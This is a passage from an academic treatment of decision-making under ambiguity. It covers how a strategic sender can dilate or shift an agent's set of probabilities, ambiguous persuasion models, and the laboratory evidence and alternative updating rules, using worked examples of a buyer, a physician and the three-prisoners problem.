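If no single source is doubtful enough to stop the agent, the sender can use several. Suppose n sources report on A with independent errors, and the agent allows the accuracy of each to be anything from 1 − r to r, whatever the accuracy of the others. Whatever the content of the reports, the agent's credal set then contains a member on which every report counts against A as strongly as that range allows. Each source therefore multiplies the lower odds by (1 − r)/r, and the sender succeeds when [r/(1 − r)]ⁿ is at least as large as the agent's margin.

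With r = 0.55, each source is almost the same as a coin toss. One report reduces the buyer's lower probability from 0.90 to 0.88. Eight reports reduce it to 0.64, and nine reduce it to just under 0.60, which is enough to stop the buyer.

| Highest accuracy of each source (r) | Sources needed to stop the buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 45 |
| 0.55 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 2 |

Even nine reports in favour of the new supplier can stop the buyer from choosing it, because the most pessimistic probability function in the set then assigns every source an accuracy of only 45 per cent. If five reports are favourable and four unfavourable, the most pessimistic function assigns the favourable sources accuracies slightly below 50 per cent and the unfavourable ones accuracies slightly above it. The buyer has no information that rules out either combination. An agent with a single probability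 function that gave high and low accuracies equal probability for each source would ignore all nine reports.

If the nine reports instead come from one source with a single fixed accuracy, each member of the buyer's credal set must use the same accuracy for every report, even though the buyer does not know what it is. Favourable and unfavourable reports then cancel, so only the difference between their numbers matters. A split of five to four has the same effect as one report and leaves the buyer's lower probability at 0.88. To stop the buyer, the source would have to give the same answer nine times in a row, and no member of the set gives that a probability above about 0.5 per cent.

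A sender that doesn't have to fix the number of reports can get around this by committing to let the source keep reporting until one answer leads the other by nine. The lead is certain to reach nine eventually, and the buyer's probability then ranges from just under 0.60 to 0.98, whichever answer is ahead. By a standard result on random walks, this takes 81 reports on average if the accuracy is exactly 1/2 and fewer otherwise. One fixed source can therefore have the same effect as nine separate ones, but it needs many more reports.

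Repeated use of one source also gives the agent a chance to learn how good that source is. Epstein and Schneider illustrate this in their work on learning with urns of five balls. A coin toss determines the colour of one ball, and the agent knows only that the other four include at least one black and one white. If all the draws come from the same urn, the agent can expect to learn the proportion of black balls. In another version, a new administrator replaces the four balls before each draw, without knowing what earlier administrators did. The agent then has little reason to think that past draws will help it predict the next set of four. Even after long, identical records from the two arrangements, Epstein and Schneider expect the agent to prefer a bet on the urn that does not change.

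A consultant with a long record is like the fixed urn, while a succession of consultants unknown to the buyer is like the changing urn. A sender who wants doubts to accumulate should therefore use a new source each time.

### A true statement chosen by an unknown rule

A sender can also cause dilation with statements that the agent knows are true. The standard example is the three-prisoners problem. Three prisoners, A, B and C, are awaiting execution, and the authorities have chosen one at random to pardon. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. A argues that the answer can't reveal anything about his own chances, because at least one of those two will be executed anyway. The guard truthfully says "B".

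If C is the one with the pardon, the guard has to say "B". If A is, the guard can name either B or C. Let δ be the probability that he then says "B". As Gong and Meng work out, A's chance of a pardon after hearing "B" is

(δ/3)/(δ/3 + 1/3) = δ/(1 + δ).

The story doesn't specify δ, so A's chance ranges from 0 to 1/2. If the guard had said "C", A's chance would have been (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which also ranges from 0 to 1/2. A's exact probability of 1/3 widens to the same interval whichever name he hears.

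| Chance that the guard names B if A has the pardon (δ) | A's chance after "B" | A's chance after "C" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Many people wrongly answer that A's chance rises to 1/2, because only A and C are left. The same reasoning would also give 1/2 after "C", so A could raise his chance just by asking. According to Grünwald and Halpern, the mistake is to consider only who has the pardon and ignore what the guard would say in each case. For instance, if A knows that the guard avoids naming C whenever he can, A can infer from "C" that B has the pardon. Conditioning on the fact that a statement is true gives the right answer only if the speaker was equally likely to make the statement in every case in which it is true. This requires δ to be 1 for the answer "B" and 0 for the answer "C".

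Gong and Meng also object to the wide interval. An agent whose lower probability is 0 after either name is using δ = 0 if the guard says "B" and δ = 1 if he says "C", and no guard can have both values. Gong and Meng compare this to a statistical model that overfits its data. The objection is good against an agent that considers both answers together before it asks. It is weaker once the guard has spoken, since the agent has heard only one name and knows of no reason to exclude the value of δ that makes the probability 0.

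The same effect occurs without the odd circumstances of the story. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) discusses someone who rolls a fair die and announces either that the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4, or that it is 3, 4, 5 or 6. If the result is 3 or 4, both announcements are true. If the listener has no idea how the speaker chooses between them, the probability of "3 or 4" widens from 1/3 to the interval from 0 to 1/2 after either announcement, just as A's chance of a pardon does.

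The same structure can stop the buyer from acting even when the statement sounds reassuring. Suppose the new supplier can be unreliable in only two ways, each with probability 5 per cent: it has too few lorries or too little warehouse space, but not both. A trade association that knows the facts must truthfully say either "it has enough lorries" or "it has enough warehouse space". It chooses the second. Taken at face value, this rules out one of the two problems and raises the buyer's probability that the supplier is reliable from 0.90 to about 0.95.

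But if the supplier is reliable, the association could have made either statement. Let δ be the probability that it would mention the warehouse in that case. The buyer's odds become 0.9δ/0.05 = 18δ. If δ could be anything from 0 to 1, the buyer's probability runs from 0 to 0.95, and praise for the lorries would have had the same effect. The buyer wonders, as readers of reference letters often do, why the association praised one thing and not the other.

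This can work even if the buyer knows something about δ. Its odds fall to the threshold if δ might be as low as 1/12, and the statement about the lorries has the same effect if δ might be as high as 11/12. But if the buyer were sure that δ lay between 0.1 and 0.9, its lower probability would be 0.64 after either statement, and it would switch.

Van Ommen and colleagues analyse unknown selection rules as a game against a quizmaster who tries to make the truth as hard to predict as possible, but they think real senders rarely have this motive. A newspaper wants to sell copies, for example, and a company wants its results to look good. This fairly describes most communication, but a sender who gains when the agent doesn't act has a reason to confuse the agent.

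### What blocks the sender

Pedersen and Wheeler emphasise that a message cannot cause dilation if the agent knows it is completely independent of the event. For a source of doubtful accuracy, independence means an accuracy of exactly 1/2 under every member of the credal set, and the agent can then ignore its reports. The message must be independent of the particular event in question, because even a fair coin that is independent of everything else can dilate a suitably constructed event.

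Knowing the source's reliability also protects the agent. If the agent knows the exact accuracy, one message lowers the probability of A and the other raises it. Rough knowledge may be enough. Suppose the buyer can check a source against questions whose answers it already knows, and follows Bradley's suggestion by limiting the weight of each prior in its credal set, here to the equivalent of ten imaginary earlier trials. If the source is right in three of six checks, its accuracy lies between 3/16 and 13/16. A further message then leaves the buyer's lower probability at 0.67, and the buyer switches. After only four checks with two right answers, the range would be 1/7 to 6/7, just wide enough to stop the buyer from switching. These checks don't help with sources that the buyer meets only once.

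An agent that does not know how the sender chooses among true messages can sometimes ask a question that leaves the sender no choice. Van Ommen and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the possible messages do not overlap, because then only one of them is true. Prisoner A could have asked, "Will B be executed?" His chance of survival would become 1/2 if the guard said yes and 0 if he said no. Similarly, the buyer could ask whether the new supplier has enough warehouse space. A yes would raise its probability to 0.95 and a no would lower it to 0. Both questions work only if the sender answers truthfully.

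More generally, the agent needs to know what it could have been told as well as what it was told. Gong and Meng, who credit this point to Glenn Shafer, illustrate it with a fair coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler, two fighters the agent knows nothing about. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If the witness happened to see both results, the case is like White's coin, and the probability of heads widens to the whole range from 0 to 1. But if the witness means that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance of winning becomes exactly 1/2, and the probability of heads does not change. A sender can therefore benefit from leaving the meaning unclear, which the agent can prevent by asking how the report came about.

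The sender may also have to give up some control over how its message is generated. If the sender chooses the code or the selection rule, the agent can consider which choice would suit the sender and narrow its credal set accordingly. Cheng therefore requires that the sender have no say in which rule generates the message, and suggests leaving the choice to a third party or to a draw from an Ellsberg urn. The agent must also be willing to receive the message. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) points out that an agent that would abandon its earlier plan on hearing an ambiguous message has an incentive to opt out beforehand.

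Finally, the sender has to know a lot about the agent. A source with r = 0.87 is enough to stop the buyer if its threshold is 0.6. But if the threshold is really 0.5, the same source leaves the buyer's lower probability at 0.57, and the buyer switches.

Besides the agent's intervals, the sender needs to know how each member of the credal set combines values from them. Shishkin and Ortoleva describe a set in which a message of doubtful accuracy removes ambiguity. Suppose one member gives red a probability of 0.3 and the message an accuracy of 0.7, while the other gives red 0.7 and the message an accuracy of 0.3. If the message is "red", both members arrive at 1/2. An agent with a threshold of 0.4 would refuse to bet on red before the message, when its lower probability is 0.3, but would accept afterwards, so the sender would cause the action it wanted to prevent.

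A sender needs to know less about the agent if it can make its message completely ambiguous, like the light with the unknown code. Such a message reduces the agent's lower probability to 0 from any starting value between 0 and 1, so the agent won't act if its threshold for acting is above 0. The sender must still know what the agent does by default. If the buyer has already signed with the new supplier and would have to act to cancel, the same message makes it keep the new supplier.

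## Strategic senders in theory and in the laboratory

The buyer knows that its present supplier wants to keep the contract, so it might discount what the supplier says. Economists have worked out how much influence a sender has when the receiver knows the sender's aims. Ambiguous messages can increase this influence, depending largely on when the receiver decides.

### Ordinary messages

The standard model is Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The sender and the receiver start with the same single probability for each state of the world. The sender publicly commits to an experiment, a rule that fixes the probability of each message in each state. The receiver updates on the message by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected value. Because the rule is public and binding, the receiver knows exactly what each message means, even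 if the sender chose the rule out of self-interest. The only limit on what the sender can make the receiver believe is that the receiver's updated probabilities must average, across messages, to its original probability. This is why the supplier could keep the buyer at most one time in four.

### A drug company and a physician

In *Ambiguous Persuasion*, Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018) let the sender commit to an ambiguous experiment. The sender designs several ordinary experiments and gives them to a third party, who draws a ball from an Ellsberg urn to decide which one to use. Neither the sender nor the receiver learns which ball was drawn or what the urn contains. Both start with a single probability for each state, update member by member and follow the worst-case rule. A receiver that is indifferent between two actions takes the one the sender prefers.

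In their opening example, a company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic. The brand-name drug always works, but the generic may not. Suppose a treatment that works is worth 10 to the physician, one that fails is worth 0, and the brand-name drug costs 4 more than the generic. The brand-name drug is then worth 6 for certain. If the generic is effective with probability 0.9, it is worth 9 on average, so the physician prescribes it. She would switch to the brand-name drug only if that probability fell to 0.6.

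These are the same probability and threshold as the buyer's, so an ordinary experiment can win her over at most a quarter of the time. An ambiguous one always works:

1. The company arranges a test that finds out for certain whether the generic is effective and reports the result as "e" or "i". Under one experiment, "i" means ineffective and "e" means effective. Under the other, the meanings are reversed.
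2. The physician sees "i". Her probability that the generic is effective becomes 0 under the first experiment and 1 under the second. If she had seen "e", she would have had the same two probabilities, the other way round.
3. The lowest expected value of the generic is now 0, and the brand-name drug is still worth 6. She prescribes the brand-name drug whichever letter she sees.

The physician ends up with 6, although she would have averaged 9 if she had heard nothing. Beauchêne and colleagues suggest that a real company could do something similar by reporting trial data while staying vague about how it generated them.

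The example depends heavily on member-by-member updating. The letter "i" has probability 0.1 under the first experiment and 0.9 under the second, so seeing it is evidence that the second is in use and that the generic works. The physician, however, keeps both experiments in her credal set and gives this evidence no weight.

Beauchêne and colleagues generalise the example to any finite number of states and actions. Suppose one action is best for the sender in every state and also has the highest worst-case payoff for the receiver. Then some ambiguous experiment makes the receiver always take that action. No ordinary experiment can do this if the receiver would have chosen a different action without a message.

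### How the sender protects itself

The drug company has no reason to avoid ambiguity, even if it also follows the worst-case rule, because it gets the outcome it wants under both experiments. A second example from the same paper shows what else a sender needs when one experiment is better for it than the other. In this example, the physician has three options, and a new drug is poor or good with equal probability.

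| Prescription | Value to the company | Value to the physician if the new drug is poor | Value to the physician if the new drug is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's generic | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Company's old drug | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Company's new drug | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The physician prefers the generic if her probability that the new drug is good is below 1/4, the new drug if it is above 3/4, and the old drug in between. The best ordinary experiment gives bad news half the time, lowering her probability to 1/4, and good news half the time, raising it to 3/4. Since she breaks ties in the company's favour, she prescribes the old drug after bad news and the new one after good news, and the company's average payoff is 1/2.

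The company would like good news to be more frequent. Good news could come two-thirds of the time if bad news lowered the physician's probability to 0, but she would then prescribe the generic after bad news. So the company makes the bad news ambiguous. Under experiment 1, bad news means a probability of 0 and comes a third of the time. Under experiment 2, it means a probability of 1/4 and comes half the time. Good news means a probability of 3/4 under both. After bad news, the generic has an expected value of 3 under experiment 1 and 2 under experiment 2. Because the lower of these is no better than the old drug's 2, the physician prescribes the old drug.

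This arrangement is worth 2/3 to the company under experiment 1 but still only 1/2 under experiment 2, so a company that judges by the worst case has gained nothing yet. It can solve this by using synonyms, which are different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of probabilities. Suppose it has two vocabularies, "good" and "bad", and "favourable" and "unfavourable". It designs two combined experiments, each of which runs experiment 1 with probability 0.9 and experiment 2 with probability 0.1. The first combined experiment reports the results of experiment 1 as "good" or "bad" and those of experiment 2 as "favourable" or "unfavourable". The second combined experiment swaps the vocabularies.

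Both "bad" and "unfavourable" could now have come from either experiment, so the physician responds to both as she did to the original bad news. But the company averages 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65 under either combined experiment, and it can get as close to 2/3 as it likes by replacing 0.9 with a number closer to 1. Beauchêne and colleagues prove that a sender can always hedge this way, so its own dislike of ambiguity doesn't limit what it can gain.

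### Ambiguity without commitment

In many settings, nobody can hold the sender to a rule. *Endogenous Ambiguity in Cheap Talk* (Kellner and Le Quement, 2017) studies a sender who sees the state, draws privately from an Ellsberg urn and then says whatever it likes. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action as close to the state as possible, while the sender wants a slightly higher action. The receiver updates member by member and follows the worst-case rule, and the sender may have any attitude to ambiguity.

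Without ambiguity, the sender can credibly reveal only a range that contains the number. If the range is 0 to 0.75, the receiver chooses the midpoint, 0.375. Suppose the sender splits the range at 0.6 and uses one word for each part, with the urn deciding which word goes with which part. After either word, the receiver thinks the number could be in the lower part, where the average is 0.3, or in the upper part, where it is 0.675. The receiver minimizes the worst-case expected loss by choosing 0.45, which has the same expected loss in both cases. The sender has no reason to cheat about the urn, because both words lead to the same action.

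The receiver's choice is now closer to what the sender wants, so the sender is willing to reveal more. Kellner and Le Quement prove that for every informative equilibrium with ordinary messages, there is one with ambiguous messages that is better for both sides. Here ambiguity improves communication, the opposite of its effect on the physician.

Beauchêne and colleagues apply the same device to a sender who can commit and a receiver who wants an action above the sender's ideal. With ordinary messages, the sender does best by revealing everything, but ambiguous messages can improve on this. If the receiver's ideal action is 0.1 above the sender's, the paper's formulas imply that ambiguity reduces the sender's average squared error from 0.0100 to about 0.0075.

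Both papers draw on a 2014 design by Bose and Renou. A mediator sends ambiguous messages to people before they take part in a mechanism, such as an auction. Each participant's belief about the others widens from a single probability function to a set of them. The designer can then exploit the participants' aversion to ambiguity to achieve outcomes that would otherwise be impossible.

### Receivers who plan first

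*Ambiguous Persuasion* (Cheng, 2025) keeps the main assumptions of Beauchêne and colleagues but changes when the receiver decides. The receiver chooses an action for each possible message after seeing the ambiguous experiment but before seeing any message, and then carries out this plan.

In Cheng's example, a voter chooses between the status quo, worth 0, and a new policy that gains 1 or loses 0.5 with equal probability. The voter prefers the new policy when the probability of a gain is above 1/3, and so initially favors it. A politician who wants the status quo can get it three-quarters of the time with an ordinary experiment. If the politician instead sends a perfectly accurate message in a code the voter doesn't know, and the voter decides after receiving it, the politician always gets the status quo.

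A voter who plans ahead compares plans that cover every message. Always choosing the new policy gains 0.25 on average under either reading of the code. Always keeping the status quo gains 0, and choosing the new policy after only one of the messages loses 0.25 if the voter has the code backwards. The voter therefore plans to choose the new policy every time, and the politician would have done better with the ordinary experiment.

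Cheng proves that this holds generally. If both sides follow the worst-case rule and share a single probability for each state, and the receiver plans ahead, the sender can gain no more with ambiguous experiments than with ordinary ones. By the minimax theorem, the receiver's best plan against a set of experiments is also a best plan against some single experiment in the set. The sender could use that experiment alone and get the same plan from the receiver. This can't leave the sender worse off, because a worst-case sender values the whole set by its worst member.

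The same paper states that the result also holds if the two sides start with sets of probabilities for the states. A later note, *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (Cheng, 2025), finds that the proof does not extend to this case. The receiver's worst case may be a mixture of two situations, each with its own prior and experiment, and there may be no single prior and experiment that produces that mixture. A plan that is best against the whole set of experiments might then not be best against any single one. The note proves that the sender gains nothing when there are two states and two actions and both sides share a set of priors, but the general question is open.

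The theorem also requires a worst-case sender. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* keeps the planning receiver and the single prior but gives the sender and receiver less extreme attitudes to ambiguity. Both assign probabilities to the experiments, but an ambiguity-averse receiver dislikes variation in its expected payoff across experiments, so it acts as though the experiments that are worse for it were more probable than they are.

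With these preferences, a sender can sometimes gain. In the paper's main example, a regulator tests banks that are weak or sound with equal probability, then recommends a cautious or a bold investment to an investor. The cautious investment is worth 1 to both of them if the banks are weak and 0 if they are sound. The bold investment is worth −1 to both if the banks are weak and 2 if they are sound. The investor can also speculate, which is worth 2 to the investor if the banks are weak and −4 if they are sound, but is worth −4 to the regulator in either case.

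The investor speculates if its probability that the banks are sound falls below 1/5. The best ordinary test therefore recommends caution whenever the banks are weak and a quarter of the time when they are sound, so that a recommendation of caution leaves that probability at exactly 1/5. This test is worth 1.25 to each side. A perfectly accurate test would be worth 1.5 to each if the investor followed its advice, but the investor would speculate when advised to be cautious. A test that always recommended caution would be worth 0.5.

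If the regulator makes it ambiguous which of the last two tests it will use, an ambiguity-neutral investor would follow the advice only if the accurate test had a probability of 0.75 or less. An ambiguity-averse investor gives extra weight to the useless test, and in one numerical version it follows the advice up to a probability of 0.78. An ambiguity-neutral regulator then averages 1.28, and the investor is better off too.

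This method works because both sides prefer the accurate test, but the investor would disobey it if it were the only one. The paper proves that such a gain is impossible when the receiver has only two actions, such as staying or leaving. If a receiver told to stay would rather leave, following all the advice is worse for it than always leaving, which it can do without any messages. An experiment whose advice it does follow must be at least as good for it as always leaving. An experiment the receiver would disobey is therefore never better for it than one it would obey.

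The gain also disappears if the sender knows, when it commits, which experiment the ambiguity will select, and the receiver is aware that the sender knows. Whatever such a sender knew, it would accept no less than its payoff from the best ordinary experiment, and the receiver's best response prevents it from getting more.

| Source | Starting beliefs | Sender | Receiver | When the receiver chooses | Does ambiguity help the sender? |
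|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauchêne and colleagues | Single prior | Commits, worst-case | Worst-case | After the message | Often |
| Kellner and Le Quement | Single prior, all states equally likely | Does not commit, any attitude to ambiguity | Worst-case | After the message | Yes, and it helps the receiver |
| Cheng, main theorem | Single prior | Commits, worst-case | Worst-case | Before the message | No |
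| Cheng, later note | Shared set of priors, two states | Commits, worst-case | Worst-case, two actions | Before the message | No |
| *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* | Single prior | Commits, neutral or averse to ambiguity | Averse to ambiguity | Before the message | Never with two actions, sometimes with three |

### Receivers who follow the unanimity rule

None of these theorems is about Bewley's agent, which follows the unanimity rule. Applying that rule to each example shows that only some of the theorems carry over to this agent.

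If the physician's default is the brand-name drug, the result is the same as before. After either letter, the generic is worse under one of the two experiments, so she keeps prescribing the brand-name drug. If her default is the generic, she keeps prescribing the generic, because the brand-name drug is worse if the generic works, whereas a worst-case physician would have switched. The company then does worse than it would have with an ordinary experiment, which could have led her to prescribe the brand-name drug one time in four.

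For a unanimity receiver, the sender's favourite action has to be the default, but it does not have to be safe. If the receiver decides after seeing the message, a fully ambiguous code keeps the receiver at the default unless some alternative is better in every state.

The example with three drugs carries over if the old drug is the default. After bad news, the generic is better under experiment 1 but only equally good under experiment 2, so the physician keeps to the old drug. Good news has to raise her probability slightly above 3/4, because she won't leave the default for a drug that is only equally good. The company can still get close to 2/3. This fits Beauchêne and colleagues' remark that their method requires only that the receiver's choice after a message depend on its updated set of probabilities. Bewley's rule meets this condition once the default is fixed and there is a way to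 choose among several improvements.

Kellner and Le Quement's mechanism does not work on a unanimity receiver. When the number could average 0.3 or 0.675, a unanimity receiver whose default is 0.375 stays there, because a higher action is worse if the average is 0.3 and a lower one is worse if it is 0.675. The receiver would keep any default between those two averages, so the ambiguity would not move its action towards 0.45.

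Ambiguity also doesn't help a sender who wants a unanimity receiver to leave its default, at least when there is only one alternative. The receiver leaves after a message only if the alternative is better under every experiment in the set. It would then also leave after the same message from any one of those experiments used alone, so the sender can do at least as well with a single experiment. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* proves a related result for receivers who average over experiments and decide after the message. It covers games in which the receiver must be more than 50 per cent sure of a particular state before it leaves the default, and starts far enough from that threshold. If the default is safe, ambiguity never helps a sender who ranks the default last.

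Cheng's main theorem extends to unanimity receivers that choose whole plans. The proof requires the receiver's plan to be best against some experiment in the set. By the same minimax argument, if the receiver can randomise, this holds for any plan that no other plan beats under every experiment. In the voter example, always choosing the new policy beats always keeping the status quo by 0.25 under every experiment, so even a voter whose default is the status quo would plan to leave it.

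### Do people's valuations fall?

The persuasion models in which receivers decide after the message assume that a message of unknown reliability can make a bet look worse, whatever the message is. Shishkin and Ortoleva tested this assumption in the laboratory, using a half-and-half urn and a bag of chips that determined whether the computer's report was true.

Participants chose a colour and could win $20 if the ball matched it. To measure how much they valued the bet, the experimenters asked them to choose between it and each of a list of sure amounts from $0 to $20. Participants did this once without a message and once after a message, with a fresh urn each time. They also said whether they would accept a prize up to $5 smaller to receive or avoid the message. They answered the same questions about an urn of unknown composition, in some cases before the questions about the known urn. The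 experimenters classified participants as ambiguity-averse if, without a message, they valued the bet on the known urn more than the bet on the unknown one. The computer picked one question at random for payment.

For the known urn, if the report's accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.8, as in their illustration, the theory predicts that the lower probability of either colour falls to 0.2. A participant who is neutral about risk and follows the worst-case rule should then lower their valuation of the bet from $10 to $4, whatever the report is. They should also be willing to give up part of the prize to avoid hearing the report. Someone who likes ambiguity and judges the bet by its highest expected value should value it at $16 after the report. Maximum-likelihood updating predicts the same changes, because every member of the set gives each report probability 1/2.

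Most participants who were averse to ambiguity or neutral about it did not change their valuation, and the median change among the averse participants was zero. More averse participants were no more likely to lower their valuation, and they typically put no value on receiving or avoiding the message. Participants who liked ambiguity behaved more as the theory predicts. They raised their valuations substantially, and those who liked ambiguity more raised them more, though many still put a value close to zero on the message.

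When the urn's composition was unknown, ambiguity-averse participants raised their valuations slightly and ambiguity-seeking participants lowered theirs. Changes in either direction are consistent with the theory, because an ambiguous message can remove ambiguity as well as add it. The changes also show that participants had not stopped paying attention to messages.

Shishkin and Ortoleva offer two kinds of explanation. People may revise their beliefs by a rule other than member-by-member updating, such as proxy updating, or may form a plan before the message and keep to it. Or they may update member by member when they process a message, but choose not to process one that can only hurt them. All of these explanations predict an unchanged valuation for the known urn, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

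Cheng takes the result as evidence that many people do what was best in advance. An experiment by Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2012) suggests otherwise. Kellner and Le Quement report that, in its multi-stage version of Ellsberg's problem, fewer participants kept to their earlier plans than made choices that depended only on what was still possible. Choices under member-by-member updating also depend only on what is still possible.

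The experiment is also a weak test of the unanimity rule, because it gave participants no default. A Bewley agent whose probability of winning ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 cannot rank the $20 bet against any sure amount between $4 and $16. If a list forces the agent to switch between the bet and the sure amount at some point, it could switch at $10, as before the message, even though its probability interval has widened. A better test would give participants either the bet or a sum of money and ask whether they wanted to exchange it for the other. Under the unanimity rule, dilation would make them refuse more often after the message, whichever they held.

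### Experiments with informative messages

Other experiments find that people do respond to ambiguity in messages. Epstein and Halevy gave participants signals about an ambiguous state. The signals always pointed in the right direction, but their strength was unknown. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that this ambiguity significantly increased departures from Bayesian updating. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Liang, in which participants reacted less to uncertain signals than to simple ones of the same average accuracy, especially when the news was good.

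Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) made messages depend on private draws from urns of unknown composition. Shishkin and Ortoleva describe an early version with three possible messages, one of which was informative. Participants' reactions were related to their attitudes to ambiguity, but they reacted in much the same way when the chances were known and came in several stages. This suggests that some of the response is to complexity rather than ambiguity.

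These findings are compatible with the zero median because none of the three experiments tests dilation. Either their messages carried information or the bets were ambiguous to begin with. Participants in Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment could also ignore the report without losing anything, because they had no reason to think it was true more often than false, whereas someone who ignores a signal that always points the right way loses useful evidence. People may therefore react to ambiguity when they have a reason to use the message, and otherwise ignore the message.

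Whether a sender should use such messages depends on how many people disregard them. Suppose some receivers widen their probabilities fully after a message in an unknown code, and the rest ignore it and act as they would have anyway. The code then works only on the first group, whereas the best ordinary experiment works on everyone some of the time. The drug company's ordinary experiment succeeds a quarter of the time, so the company gains from the code if more than a quarter of physicians are in the first group. The politician needs more than three-quarters of voters to be in it. If voters behaved like the participants who were averse to ambiguity or neutral about it, fewer than half would be in the first group, and the politician should use the ordinary experiment.

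## Other rules for revising the set

The drug company's code works because the physician updates member by member, which keeps both experiments in her credal set. Other rules drop some members or change how much each one counts. Some of these rules keep an agent acting where member-by-member updating would stop it, but several make its beliefs move in a direction that a sender can predict before the evidence arrives.

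### Keeping only the best predictors

Under maximum-likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the members of its credal set that gave the evidence the highest probability, and conditions them on that evidence. A physician using this rule who sees the letter "i" keeps only the experiment in which "i" means "effective", because that experiment made the letter nine times as likely. She concludes that the generic works and goes on prescribing it, as she also does if she sees "e".

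The rule has no effect if every member gives the evidence the same probability. This happens in Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment, so an accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8 still widens the probability of red from 1/2 to that range.

The result is different for the buyer, whose probability that the new supplier is reliable starts at 0.9. Suppose a source's accuracy is again between 0.2 and 0.8. The report "reliable" has probability 0.74 if the accuracy is 0.8 and 0.26 if it is 0.2, so the buyer keeps only 0.8, and the probability that the supplier is reliable rises to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. If the report is "unreliable", an accuracy of 0.2 predicts it best, so the buyer concludes that the source is usually wrong, and the probability that the supplier is reliable again rises to about 0.97. Member-by-member updating would have given a range of 0.69 to 0.97 in both cases.

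Prisoner A's chance of a pardon also moves the same way whichever name he hears, rising from 1/3 to 1/2. If the guard says "B", the guard most likely to have said so is one who always names B when he has the choice. If the guard says "C", it is one who always names C when he has the choice. Either conclusion could be right by itself, but no single way of choosing names would make A's chance 1/2 in both cases.

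### Sure loss

A change of opinion that is certain in advance exposes an agent to sure loss, meaning that he will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Before the guard speaks, A thinks he has a 2/3 chance of not being pardoned, so he will pay 0.65 for a ticket worth 1 if he isn't. Afterwards he thinks he has a 1/2 chance of a pardon, so he will pay 0.45 for a ticket worth 1 if he is pardoned. He has then paid 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1, so he loses 0.10 either way.

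Gong and Meng show that the same pair of bets guarantees a loss whenever an agent's whole interval for an event is sure to move above or below the old one. Member-by-member updating prevents this because, under the unanimity rule, every bet the agent accepts, before or after the evidence, has positive expected value under every member of the set. The bets together therefore have positive expected value, so they can't be certain to lose.

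A predictable shift can harm the agent even if nobody offers it bets. Suppose the new supplier wants the buyer to sign an exclusive contract, which is worth signing only if the probability that the supplier is reliable is above 0.95. The buyer's probability is 0.9, so it refuses. The supplier can then get the buyer to sign by arranging a report of unknown accuracy. The maximum-likelihood rule, which kept the buyer from freezing, now leads it to sign the contract whatever the report says, even though the report may be no more accurate than a coin toss.

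The shift can also go the other way. *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) gives an example in which someone picks one of two urns at random and draws a ball from it. The first urn holds two red and two green balls. The second also holds four balls, but the agent knows only that it has at least one of each colour. Whichever colour is drawn, the composition of the second urn that best predicts the draw is three balls of that colour and one of the other, so the probability that the ball came from the first urn falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

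The present supplier can use this idea to stop the buyer from switching, by hiring an auditor who gives every supplier one of six colours. Reliable suppliers get a colour at random, and the buyer has no idea which colours unreliable ones get. If the new supplier gets green, the hypothesis that best predicts this is that unreliable suppliers always get green. Green then has probability 0.15 + 0.10, where the 0.15 comes from reliable suppliers, so the probability that the new supplier is reliable falls to 0.6 and the buyer doesn't switch. The same happens with any other colour. With 21 colours, the probability that the new supplier is reliable would fall to 0.3. Maximum-likelihood updating therefore protects the buyer from a source of unknown accuracy but not from this slightly different scheme.

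A variant of the rule avoids dilation. In *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, Tang (2020) assumes that the agent has a single prior probability for each state of the world and is unsure only how messages arise. The agent multiplies each state's prior probability by the highest probability that any member of the set gives the message in that state, then rescales. The result is always a single probability for each state. With a source whose accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.8, the highest probability of either report is 0.8 in both states, so the buyer's probability stays at 0.9. In Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment, the probability stays at 1/2, which matches what most participants did.

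But this rule combines probabilities from different members, and Tang shows that the result can lie outside the range given by updating each member separately. The rule is also open to manipulation. With six colours, the highest probability of any given colour is 1/6 if the supplier is reliable and 1 if it is unreliable, so the buyer's probability that the supplier is reliable again falls from 0.9 to 0.6 whatever the colour. Tang proves that, under a mild condition, a sender who designs the messages can do almost as well as if it chose the agent's action in each state, limited to actions that would be best for the agent under some belief.

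### Threshold rules

Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, studies a compromise between member-by-member updating and maximum-likelihood updating. The agent finds the highest probability that any member assigned to the evidence and keeps every member that assigned it at least ρ times that probability. Member-by-member updating is the case where ρ is 0, and maximum-likelihood updating is the case where ρ is 1. The agent may use different values of ρ for different kinds of evidence.

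For the buyer and a source with an accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8, the result is the same after either report:

| Fraction of the best likelihood required (ρ) | Probability that the supplier is reliable, 0.90 before |
|---|---|
| 0.35 or less | 0.69 to 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 to 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.97 |

If ρ is below about 0.68, the interval still contains 0.90, so the rule reduces dilation but doesn't prevent it. If ρ is higher, the whole interval is above 0.90 and the buyer is open to sure loss, so no value of ρ avoids both problems.

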